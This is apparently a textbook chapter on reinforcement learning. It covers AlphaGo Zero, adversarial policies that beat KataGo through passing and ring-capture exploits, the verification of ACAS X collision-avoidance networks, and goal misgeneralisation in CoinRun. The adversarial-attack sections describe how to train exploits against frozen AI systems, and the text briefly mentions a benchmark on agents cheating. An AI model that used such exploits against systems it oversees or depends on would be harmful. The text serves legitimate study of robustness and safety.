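AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) announced as arguably the strongest Go player in history, gives its neural network a short history of the board. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the input as 17 grids of zeros and ones, each 19 by 19. Eight grids mark the current player's stones, now and at each of the previous seven steps, and eight more do the same for the opponent's. The last grid is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is, because White receives extra points, called komi, that the stones do not show.

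Eight positions are enough to recognise an ordinary ko, but a longer cycle could return to a position from before those eight. The program's search, which is separate from the network, makes up for this because it uses the exact rules and receives the list of legal moves.

### How little of the space self-play visits

Each of the board's 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10¹⁷². According to MathWorld, an arrangement is legal if every group has a liberty (an adjacent empty point). *The Number of Legal Go Positions* (Tromp, 2016) gives the exact count of legal arrangements, which is about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰. The number of states would be larger still if each state included the history of the game.

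No computer can run value iteration over so many states. AlphaGo Zero instead trains a network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program plays against itself, and before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of possible continuations. At each position s in a simulation, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

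Q is the average estimate so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The sum runs over all legal moves b. The search favours moves that the network rates highly, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the search's choices and its estimates match the results of the games.

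Both targets come from positions that arose in self-play. In its longer training run, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games of at most 722 moves each. Those games contained at most 2 × 10¹⁰ positions, or about one in every 10¹⁶⁰ legal positions. Including all the positions visited during search, the share is still below one in 10¹⁵⁶.

Training on only a tiny share of legal positions need not matter, because most legal positions are jumbles that no sensible game would produce, and a network can generalise from the positions it has seen. But a Go program is meant to handle any position that an opponent can bring about with legal moves, and self-play mostly produces positions that arise between two copies of the same player.

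### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for positions that self-play had neglected. They tested KataGo, a free program by David Wu that learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. They kept KataGo's network fixed, so its replies became part of the adversary's transition model and beating it was an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem.

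The adversary starts with random weights and learns only from its own moves. It can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see that network's weights. When it searches, it uses its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. An untrained adversary would almost never beat the full program, so the researchers started with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Later they also increased KataGo's search and raised the required win rate.

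"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" measures search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move. The paper estimates that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is stronger than any human beyond 128 visits.

### The passing attack and the dispute over the rules

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It took one corner of the board and left a few stones scattered through the much larger area that KataGo surrounded. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

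The adversary was ahead because of the scoring. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which researchers designed for computers, an empty region counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. The version in these games first removes some stones automatically, but only where the surrounding group could never be captured even if its owner kept passing. The adversary's scattered stones stayed on the board, so most of KataGo's territory did not count. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them before counting, in which case KataGo would have won easily.

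Critics therefore objected that the adversary had not won the game people play. Some suggested that KataGo had passed because it had learned or been configured to play like a human. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the optional features for human-style play, and that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. KataGo trains under many rule sets and receives the current one as an input. The Tromp-Taylor version was the most common, but Wu estimates that it made up at most about 20% of the training data.

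The dispute is about which domain the researchers had specified. Their version of Go and the one people play have the same board and the same ways to place stones, but they score the same final position differently, so their rewards differ. Human play also has an extra step in which the players agree on which stones are dead. The critics are right that the passing attack reveals little about Go as people play it, but KataGo did fail in the domain Wang and colleagues had set. In a sample of 250 games, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won 1.2% of them.

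Researchers often move between these domains. AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring because human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the borders are settled. Silver and colleagues scored its matches by Chinese rules, and it still won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

The passing attack was also easy to stop. With 32 or more visits, KataGo no longer fell for it. The researchers wrote a patch that forbade KataGo to pass while it had a legal move outside completely safe territory, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But another adversary learned to exploit the patch in positions where two opposing groups share their last liberties. Whoever plays there first loses stones, so the right move is to pass, which the patched program could not do.

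### Rings of stones

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary found a weakness that does not depend on the scoring rule. It plays a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring, and the adversary wins by capturing it.

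The table gives the results against KataGo without the patch. The adversary used 600 visits throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, each at its last chance to win, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five. This may be because the search formula gives few visits to the moves that would save the ring if the network rates the ring as safe. More search helps in easier cases. For example, 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning move in eight of ten positions from games against an earlier adversary.

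The adversary ranked at about novice level on a public Go server, and a member of the research team who was new to Go beat it. But another member, an expert, learned the adversary's method from its games and won 14 out of 15 against a strong KataGo bot without any computer help. He also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

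Ring-shaped groups are rare in normal play. Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information about liberties around the ring and cannot detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as much safer than it is. Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself matters by changing the colour of one stone to break it. In their examples, the change did not affect the best moves or the safety of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The input included every stone of the ring both times, so the error lies in how the network evaluates the position.

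### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023, according to the project page *Early adversarial training*, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

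Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first, they trained KataGo and its adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might have trouble with large rings. The researchers trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

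| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
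| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, the newly trained adversary almost never won at 4,096 visits. But at 512 visits, where KataGo is already superhuman, it won most games after training with less than 5% of the defended program's compute.

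In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. The superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so an adversary group that had seemed dead survives. Missing information about earlier positions cannot explain the mistake, because KataGo had trained under superko and its network receives a grid that marks the moves the rule forbids. According to Tseng and colleagues, the gift would not have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal.

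The transformer's losses show that convolution is not the cause of the ring weakness, though a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may learn a way of judging groups that works in those games but fails on rings. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but did not test this.

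The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not show whether current versions still have the weakness. KataGo is still a standard opponent. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures whether AI agents cheat at tasks, has the agents play Go against KataGo 1.18.2, but it does not test KataGo on rings.

Unlike Rob's missing battery and the glued block, KataGo's errors don't require a new variable, so better training could in principle remove them. A little extra training did stop each particular attack, but it did not protect against rings of a slightly different shape, which a human finds no harder to handle. With a correct state space, the network can learn the right move in such positions, but KataGo's training reached them too rarely, or in too few variations, for it to do so.

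## Aircraft collision avoidance: a domain small enough to solve and check in full

An aircraft collision avoidance system solves a much smaller problem than a Go program does. It deals with the last minute or so before two aircraft might collide, and its designers can describe an encounter with about five variables. A computer can then calculate the best advice for every point on a grid of encounters. Researchers can check this advice over whole regions of the state space, although their proofs rest on assumptions about how both pilots will fly.

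### From rules to a table of scores

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS predicts both aircraft's paths by assuming constant velocity, then applies a large set of hand-written rules. In simulations, it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its advice.

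Crews do not always follow TCAS. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew obeyed an air traffic controller whose instruction conflicted with TCAS, and two aircraft collided. TCAS also raises many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, and engineers find it hard to predict how changing one rule will affect the rest.

In the early 2010s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began supporting a successor, ACAS X, which replaces most of the rules with a table of scores. ACAS Xa gives climb and descent advice to large crewed aircraft. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Other versions cover small drones and helicopters.

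The scores come from a Markov decision process. Its heaviest penalty is for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Fewer than one in ten of these events would be an actual collision. Smaller penalties apply to issuing an alert, strengthening it or reversing its direction, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often or keeps changing its advice.

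### The variables in VerticalCAS

Much of the published research uses VerticalCAS, an open model loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS X. Real aircraft carry different logic. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes a version with four variables. The "ownship" is the aircraft that carries the system, and the "intruder" is the other aircraft.

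- the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, from −3,000 to 3,000 feet
- the ownship's climb rate, from −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute
- the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, written τ, from 0 to 40 seconds
- the previous advisory.

Once a second, the system chooses one of nine advisories. "Clear of conflict" places no restriction on the pilot. One advisory prohibits climbing and another prohibits descending. Two more call for a climb or a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, and the remaining four call for strengthening a climb or a descent to at least 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute.

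This version assumes that the intruder flies level. A second paper from the same year, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), adds the intruder's climb rate as a fifth variable and widens the ranges. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) shows that both versions are narrower than the real standard. The last column below comes from its comparison.

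| | Four-variable VerticalCAS | Five-variable VerticalCAS | ACAS Xa standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | ±3,000 ft | ±8,000 ft | ±10,000 ft |
| Ownship's climb rate | ±2,500 ft/min | ±6,000 ft/min | ±10,000 ft/min |
| Intruder's climb rate | always 0 | ±6,000 ft/min | ±10,000 ft/min |
| τ | 0 to 40 s | 0 to 40 s | up to about 60 s |

The variable τ is a state abstraction that reduces the distance, direction and speed of two aircraft in the horizontal plane to one number, the time until they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. An intruder 20,500 feet away that closes at 1,000 feet per second has a τ of 20 seconds, and so does one 700 feet away that closes at 10 feet per second. The designers can merge the two cases because vertical advice does not affect horizontal motion.

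Because of the merger, the state doesn't show how long an intruder will stay close after the countdown ends. If both intruders pass straight over the ownship, the fast one is within 500 feet for about one second and the slow one for 100 seconds. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) therefore has to assume the worst case, in which the intruder stays within range forever.

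### Why the previous advisory is in the state

Suppose the ownship is level, the intruder is 200 feet below, and τ is 15 seconds. A "climb" advisory should incur a penalty if the last advisory was "descend", because it is a reversal, but not if the last advisory was already "climb". The physical situation is the same in both cases, and an MDP's reward may depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to record the previous advisory. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) notes that this lets the designer penalise reversals and strengthenings while keeping the Markov property.

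In their model, the variable also helps predict motion. The model represents a short delay by having the pilot follow the advisory from one second earlier, so the next climb rate depends on that advisory.

The system remembers one advisory, which is enough to penalise a single reversal. To enforce a rule against reversing twice in the same encounter, it would also need to count reversals. This limitation mattered when researchers added slower pilots.

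### Solving the problem backwards

In the five-variable version, the relative altitude changes each second by the difference between the two climb rates, plus half the difference between the two accelerations. Each aircraft in the model has three possible accelerations, an average one with probability 0.5 and two extremes with probability 0.25 each. An advisory therefore has nine possible results, one for each pair of accelerations.

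The computer fills in the table of scores by dynamic programming, which means solving a problem from its last step to its first. In the four-variable version the procedure is:

1. Choose a finite set of values for each variable, so that the states form a grid.
2. At τ = 0, give a large penalty to every state in which the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically.
3. At τ = 1, take each state and each advisory in turn. Average the values of the possible next states, and subtract any penalty for the advisory. If a next state falls between grid points, estimate its value from the points around it.
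4. Store the scores of all nine advisories, and use the best one as the value of the state.
5. Repeat for τ = 2, τ = 3 and so on, up to 40.

Each pass applies the Bellman equation to one layer of states. Because τ falls by one every second, each layer depends only on the layer computed just before it, so no layer needs a second pass. Rob's values needed repeated sweeps because Rob could return to the same state.

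As an example with invented penalties, suppose a near mid-air collision scores −100 and an alert scores −1. If staying silent leads to a near collision with probability 10% and advising "descend" reduces that to 1%, the expected score is −10 for silence and −2 for "descend", so the system advises a descent.

The same arithmetic can make silence the higher-scoring choice in an emergency. Let τ be one second, with the ownship climbing at 25 feet per second and the intruder flying level 110 feet above it. If the ownship keeps climbing at that rate, the gap will be 85 feet after one second. Even a downward acceleration of 16 feet per second squared, half that of gravity, would leave a gap of only 93 feet. A near collision follows with or without an alert, so silence scores −100 and an alert scores −101.

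Katz and colleagues' 2025 review shows a region of a simplified policy where the best action is to give no advice even though a collision is imminent. This is optimal for the policy's reward, but it depends on the model being correct that no advice would help. Julian and colleagues overrode this behavior in their prototype by using the advice for τ = 6 whenever less than six seconds remain.

### How fast the grid grows

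Consider an even grid over the four-variable version, with steps of 100 feet, 250 feet per minute and one second. It has 61 altitudes, 21 climb rates, 41 times and 9 previous advisories:

61 × 21 × 41 × 9 = 472,689 states

Adding the intruder's climb rate, with the same 21 values, raises the total to 9,926,469.

The published five-variable grid has 36,481,185 states, with 65 altitudes and 39 values for each climb rate. Its designers kept it small by spacing the points unevenly. Altitudes are 25 feet apart near the ownship, where small differences matter, and 1,000 feet apart at the edges. Steps of 25 feet throughout would have required 641 altitudes. With this grid, Julian and Kochenderfer solved the problem in a few minutes.

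A second intruder would add its own altitude, climb rate and countdown, multiplying the grid by another 65 × 39 × 41, to about 3.8 trillion states. ACAS X avoids this by scoring each intruder separately. For each advisory, it takes the worst score across intruders, then picks the advisory whose worst score is best. If two intruders approach from opposite sides at equal distances, a turn towards either may be equally bad, and the system may advise no turn.

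### Looking up an answer in flight

Aircraft rarely sit exactly on a grid point, so ACAS X interpolates. A relative altitude of 130 feet lies between grid points at 100 and 150 feet, so the system averages their scores, with a weight of 0.4 on the first and 0.6 on the second. When four continuous variables all fall between grid points, it combines 16 points.

Sensor readings are also uncertain, so ACAS X averages the scores over a belief state, an approximate way of handling a POMDP. The table comes from a problem in which the state is always known, so its scores leave out the benefit of waiting for better readings.

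The system applies some requirements outside the table by adding penalties during lookup, for example to suppress "descend" close to the ground. When both aircraft carry the system, one leads and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". The follower then heavily penalizes every advisory that conflicts with that message.

### Replacing the table with a network

The table for five-variable VerticalCAS, with nine scores for each state, occupies 1.22 gigabytes. The real tables are larger. Christensen and colleagues report that the raw output for ACAS X needs hundreds of gigabytes, and that even a much reduced ACAS Xu table would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory. Some of the latest flight management computers have only 512 megabytes.

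Neural networks can approximate the table in much less space. Julian and Kochenderfer trained nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, to reproduce its scores. An error in a score is harmless if the best advisory still comes first, so they penalised the networks most for scoring the best advisory too low or another too high. The networks take up 103 kilobytes and choose the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time.

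The reduction from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes overstates the compression, because the networks leave out the intruder's climb rate, which the researchers dropped to simplify their proofs. A table without that variable would occupy about 32 megabytes, so the like-for-like reduction is roughly 300-fold. The networks' policy also differs from the table's in about one case in twenty.

### Checking regions instead of samples

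Simulated encounters can show that such differences are harmless in the cases tested, but a network could still give bad advice at untested points between them. Verification tools instead take a whole box of inputs, called a cell, and calculate which advisories the network could choose inside it.

One method calculates bounds on each layer's outputs from the bounds on its inputs. Suppose a unit computes 2x − y and replaces negative results with zero. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 0 and 2. If the highest possible score for "climb" in a cell is below the lowest possible score for "descend", the network cannot output "climb" anywhere in that cell. If the bounds are too loose to determine which score is higher, the tool splits the cell and tries again.

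Sampling may miss only a few possible actions, but even one omission can matter to a proof. On a simpler problem, in which a simulated car has to get up a hill, Julian and Kochenderfer divided the state space into 341,523 cells and tried 100 random points in each. The samples missed one action that a verification tool found.

Researchers first applied such tools to networks that compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu. They checked ten properties, such as whether the network always raises an alert when an intruder is directly ahead. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes these checks as 186 problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds.

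These properties concern a single moment, but a collision results from a sequence of advisories and movements. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They rounded the state to a limited set of values and worked backwards from collisions to find the earlier states that could lead to them. Where they could not prove safety, they rounded more finely until they found encounters in which the aircraft also collided in the system without rounding. Their result is for a compressed copy of an early prototype and does not apply directly to the ACAS Xu standard.

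### What the reachability studies proved

For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer worked forwards. They split the four-variable space into 3.65 million cells and used a verification tool to find the possible advisories in each, which took 175 hours of processor time. Then they traced every possible encounter:

1. Mark all cells in which τ is 40 seconds and the system has not yet given an alert.
2. For each marked cell and each advisory possible there, calculate the full range of altitudes and climb rates that the aircraft could have one second later.
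3. Mark every cell that overlaps this range.
4. Repeat until τ reaches 0, and check whether any marked cell lies within 100 feet vertically.

No marked cell fell in the danger zone. The marked cells cover every state the modelled system can reach, and possibly some it can't. This result therefore proves that the modelled system stays out of the danger zone from every starting point in the region, not just from the grid points. If a marked cell does fall in the danger zone, the cause may be a real fault or cells that are too coarse.

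The proof assumes that the intruder flies level and that the pilot responds at once and within set limits. After most alerts, for example, it assumes the pilot accelerates at between a quarter and a third of gravity until the aircraft complies. The proof failed when the researchers allowed accelerations of up to half of gravity.

The second paper measures how much leeway the proof could tolerate. With each alert fixed to an average acceleration, the aircraft were always at least 390 feet apart vertically at τ = 0. That guaranteed distance fell to 215 feet with leeway of 2 feet per second squared either way, and to 101 feet, barely outside the danger zone, with leeway of 5. With 6, the method could no longer guarantee safety. Even the widest successful proof covers less than the MDP. It assumes the intruder flies level, whereas the MDP lets it accelerate, and it gives the pilot less freedom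 when there is no alert.

Slow pilot responses caused another failure, in which the system's advice kept reversing. Suppose the ownship is just below the intruder and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following older advice and climbs past the intruder. The system then advises a climb, but by then the pilot has started the descent, and the ownship drops back towards the intruder. With delays of up to three seconds, this cycle can repeat until the aircraft meet.

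The researchers stopped it by forbidding a second reversal, which required adding the number of reversals and the last few advisories to the state. The reachable set then no longer contained near collisions.

Turning advice was harder to verify. The researchers proved HorizontalCAS, a companion model for turns, safe with the ownship flying at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, but the proof failed when they slightly relaxed the limits on turning. Retraining the networks to alert more readily restored a small margin but also increased the number of alerts. At equal speeds the researchers could not prove safety at all, because an intruder that can manoeuvre as well as the ownship could in principle chase it, and no advisory can rule that out.

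### Probabilities and counterexamples

Reachability analysis treats a one-in-a-billion sequence of accelerations the same as a likely one. Katz and colleagues instead used model checking to put an upper limit on the probability of a near collision. They gave each acceleration a probability and always assumed the worst advisory and next cell that the bounds allow. They modelled a poor pilot, who accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time after an alert.

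Smaller cells gave a much lower upper limit on the probability. In a test with the intruder's climb rate fixed, the first 340,000 cells gave a limit of 1, which is no information. The program then split the cells near the danger zone, bringing the total to about 12 million, and the limit fell to 0.0268. The full five-variable calculation took about ten days and showed that the probability is below 0.0605 from any state with 40 seconds to go.

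The 6% chance of a near collision is an upper limit for the worst starting cell, in which both aircraft are descending fast, not an estimate for ordinary flights. It includes pessimistic assumptions about the pilot and the slack from the cells. For two aircraft in level flight, the limit was 4.73%. The method also exposed an error in the bounds that the researchers had used to generate the policy.

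Julian and colleagues called an advisory "safeable" if, after one second of following it, some further advisory could still prevent a near collision. They then used a verification tool to search for inputs at which a network chose an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one existed. The tool found such an input in 3,957 of 42,032 searches, or about 9.4%. In 2,605 of these cases, the network's advisory was "clear of conflict".

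That percentage is a share of searches, not of encounters. Some of the counterexamples showed a real problem: the network gave no alert when the intruder was close in both altitude and time. Others came from a test that no network could pass. In places, the region where "climb" is unsafeable touches the region where "descend" is unsafeable at a single point, and the network would have to switch from one advisory to the other at exactly that point to pass. The researchers proposed a looser test that would check only situations with at least two acceptable advisories.

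### The objection from hybrid systems

A hybrid system is a mathematical model that combines separate decisions, such as advisories, with continuous motion. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) take this approach in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* and criticise the alternatives. They point out that simulations cover only finitely many cases, and that an earlier model-checking study of a similar MDP replaced continuous motion with discrete steps. That study also assumed that the intruder moves at random, which they call implausible. They argue that the tools used on neural networks cannot directly handle continuous motion or curved regions.

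The objection to discretisation is weaker for the VerticalCAS proofs because they cover everything inside each cell, though they still advance time in one-second steps. The objection to the intruder model is harder to answer. One set of proofs assumes the intruder flies level, and the probabilistic study draws a new acceleration for it every second, whereas real pilots who begin to climb usually continue for a while, and some may react to the ownship.

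Cleaveland and colleagues model the encounter as a game between two pilots, in which neither knows what the other will do next and the intruder may interfere. They use a theorem prover to derive conditions under which the ownship always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision. The proofs use symbols in place of numbers, so they remain valid if a later version of ACAS X changes those numbers.

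This approach has limits too. In the models with vertical manoeuvres, the ownship's maximum acceleration must exceed the intruder's by at least the acceleration the advisory requires. The theorem shows that a safe response exists, but not that a pilot will choose it. It also does not verify the ACAS X table. The core table has 29,212,664 regions between grid points, and Cleaveland and colleagues estimate that a direct proof would have to cover at least half a trillion cases. They instead prove that any advisory that meets their conditions is safe, so somebody would still have to check whether the table's advisories meet those conditions.

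That check needs a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) takes a step towards one for an older model, in which the intruder flies straight. It transfers the safety proof from a formula that is awkward to compute to an equivalent one that a controller could evaluate in flight.

### How ACAS Xa gained acceptance

Regulators accepted ACAS Xa as a table, without a neural network. Katz and colleagues' review also describes evidence beyond proofs about a model. Engineers used nine months of radar data from across much of the continental United States to build statistical models of encounters, then simulated very large numbers of encounters. Over 15 months, they alternated between measuring the system's performance and adjusting it. Two flight-test campaigns included 279 scripted encounters, and ordinary line pilots then used the system for nine months.

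Standards bodies in the United States and Europe publish the requirements, including the program code for the logic. The FAA then issues an order on how to build compliant equipment, and each installation needs further approval. After deployment, the system broadcasts a report whenever it tells a pilot to manoeuvre, so that regulators can find encounters in which it behaved badly. Unlike a proof about the model, this monitoring can reveal situations that the designers left out of the model.

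The review concludes that neural networks will require new certification processes. The table made certification easier for ACAS X because its scores are fixed and manufacturers only need to look them up. A network trained to imitate the table also raises the question of where the imitation fails.

### Safety nets for compressed networks

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues studied a direct answer to that question, which they call a safety net: a network together with a list of its mistakes. To build the list, they run the network on every grid point, compare its advice with the original table, and store the correct advice wherever the two differ. In operation, the program checks the list first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

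| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the list of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combination agrees with the table at every grid point, however poor the network is. A worse network only makes the list longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that this would meet several requirements proposed by the European aviation regulator that are hard to satisfy with ordinary test sets.

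The guarantee holds only at the grid points. Between them, ACAS X interpolates, while the safety net rounds each state to the nearest grid point. Far from the ownship's altitude, this rounding can be as much as 500 feet. A system that agrees with the table also reproduces any fault in it, including issuing no alert when a near collision seems unavoidable.

Christensen and colleagues overstate the memory saving by comparing their safety nets, which return only an advisory, with the 4 gigabytes needed for ACAS Xu, which also stores scores. A plain list with one byte for each grid point would do the same job as the safety nets. It would take about 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than a sixth of the safety net's size, and about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS, compared with 4.76 MiB for the safety net. They estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VerticalCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, smaller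 than the plain list. Dropping the scores is also a drawback, because ACAS X needs them to average over uncertain states and to combine advice about several intruders.

A version of HorizontalCAS for real aircraft would need a much larger domain. HorizontalCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds of up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. Each of the 40 networks in HorizontalCAS covers 53,792 grid points. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable part of the full ACAS Xu domain would have about 1.2 billion grid points.

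## CoinRun: training levels that cover less than the intended scope

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character collects the coin, hits an obstacle or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents perform on levels they were not trained on. A program can generate any number of these levels.

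The obstacles differ from level to level, but the coin is always at the end. Someone who wants an agent to collect coins presumably wants it to collect them wherever they are, so the intended scope is wider than the training set. KataGo encountered rings of stones too rarely in training, whereas an agent trained on standard CoinRun never encounters a coin in the middle of a level.

### Moving the coin

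Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The agents' neural networks took the screen image as input, and the agents earned 10 points for each coin. When the researchers then tested them in levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

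Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which is when an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but acts as if it had a different goal. If the agent had died at the first obstacle, the failure would have been one of capability. They argue that pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

Agents sometimes take the coin by accident because it lies in their path. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels and compared the trained agent with a simple program that only moves right and jumps at random. The agent took the coin in 59.13% of levels and the program in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the coin was in view behind the agent, but the agent kept jumping against the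 right-hand wall.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often in tests, and they missed it even less as that share increased. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a version in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of each training level. Agents trained this way could collect coins anywhere in a level, so their training did not have to include every position in the intended scope.

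### Why the reward could not separate the two goals

In every original training level, the rules "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" lead to the same place and earn the same 10 points. A learning method that compares policies by their rewards therefore has no basis for choosing between them, even with a million more levels of the same kind.

The CoinRun failure came from the training levels, not from the state description or the reward. Rob failed at the two doors because the state lacked a variable, but the CoinRun screen shows the coin. The written reward was also correct, since it rewarded getting the coin and not reaching the end. In terms of the four sets of states, a level with the coin in the middle can be described in pixels and belongs to the intended scope, but no training level leads to it.

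Which rule the agent learns then depends on the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are easier to learn or that give more frequent signs of progress. They also found that the agent's policy, which chooses its actions, had learned a different goal from its critic, which estimates future reward and is used to improve the policy during training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the agent kept running right in all 114 cases.

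Placing some coins randomly gives an agent that seeks the coin slightly more reward than one that always runs right. Suppose the agent that always runs right takes 55.5% of randomly placed coins, like Armstrong and colleagues' simple program. If 2% of levels have a random coin, that agent loses at most 0.02 × 44.5%, or about 0.9%, of the available reward. That was enough to change what the CoinRun agents learned, but a difference this small can easily go undetected in other tasks.

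Sometimes the designer has not settled the goal either. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, which can't be determined from the training mazes because the target there was always both yellow and a line.

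### Atari games made easier

When an agent does badly in a changed game, the change may have made the game harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore tested agents mainly on easier versions of the games they were trained on. They created more than 200 variations of Atari games by altering values in the games' memory. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's height from the paddle's. In one variation, the paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. An agent that watches the ball should do at least as well as before. Another variation stops all the cars in Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road.

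After training on the original games for 200 million frames, every type of agent scored lower overall on about 30 variations of 17 games. The best type, IMPALA, still beat expert human scores on average, but in a separate comparison with people, it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

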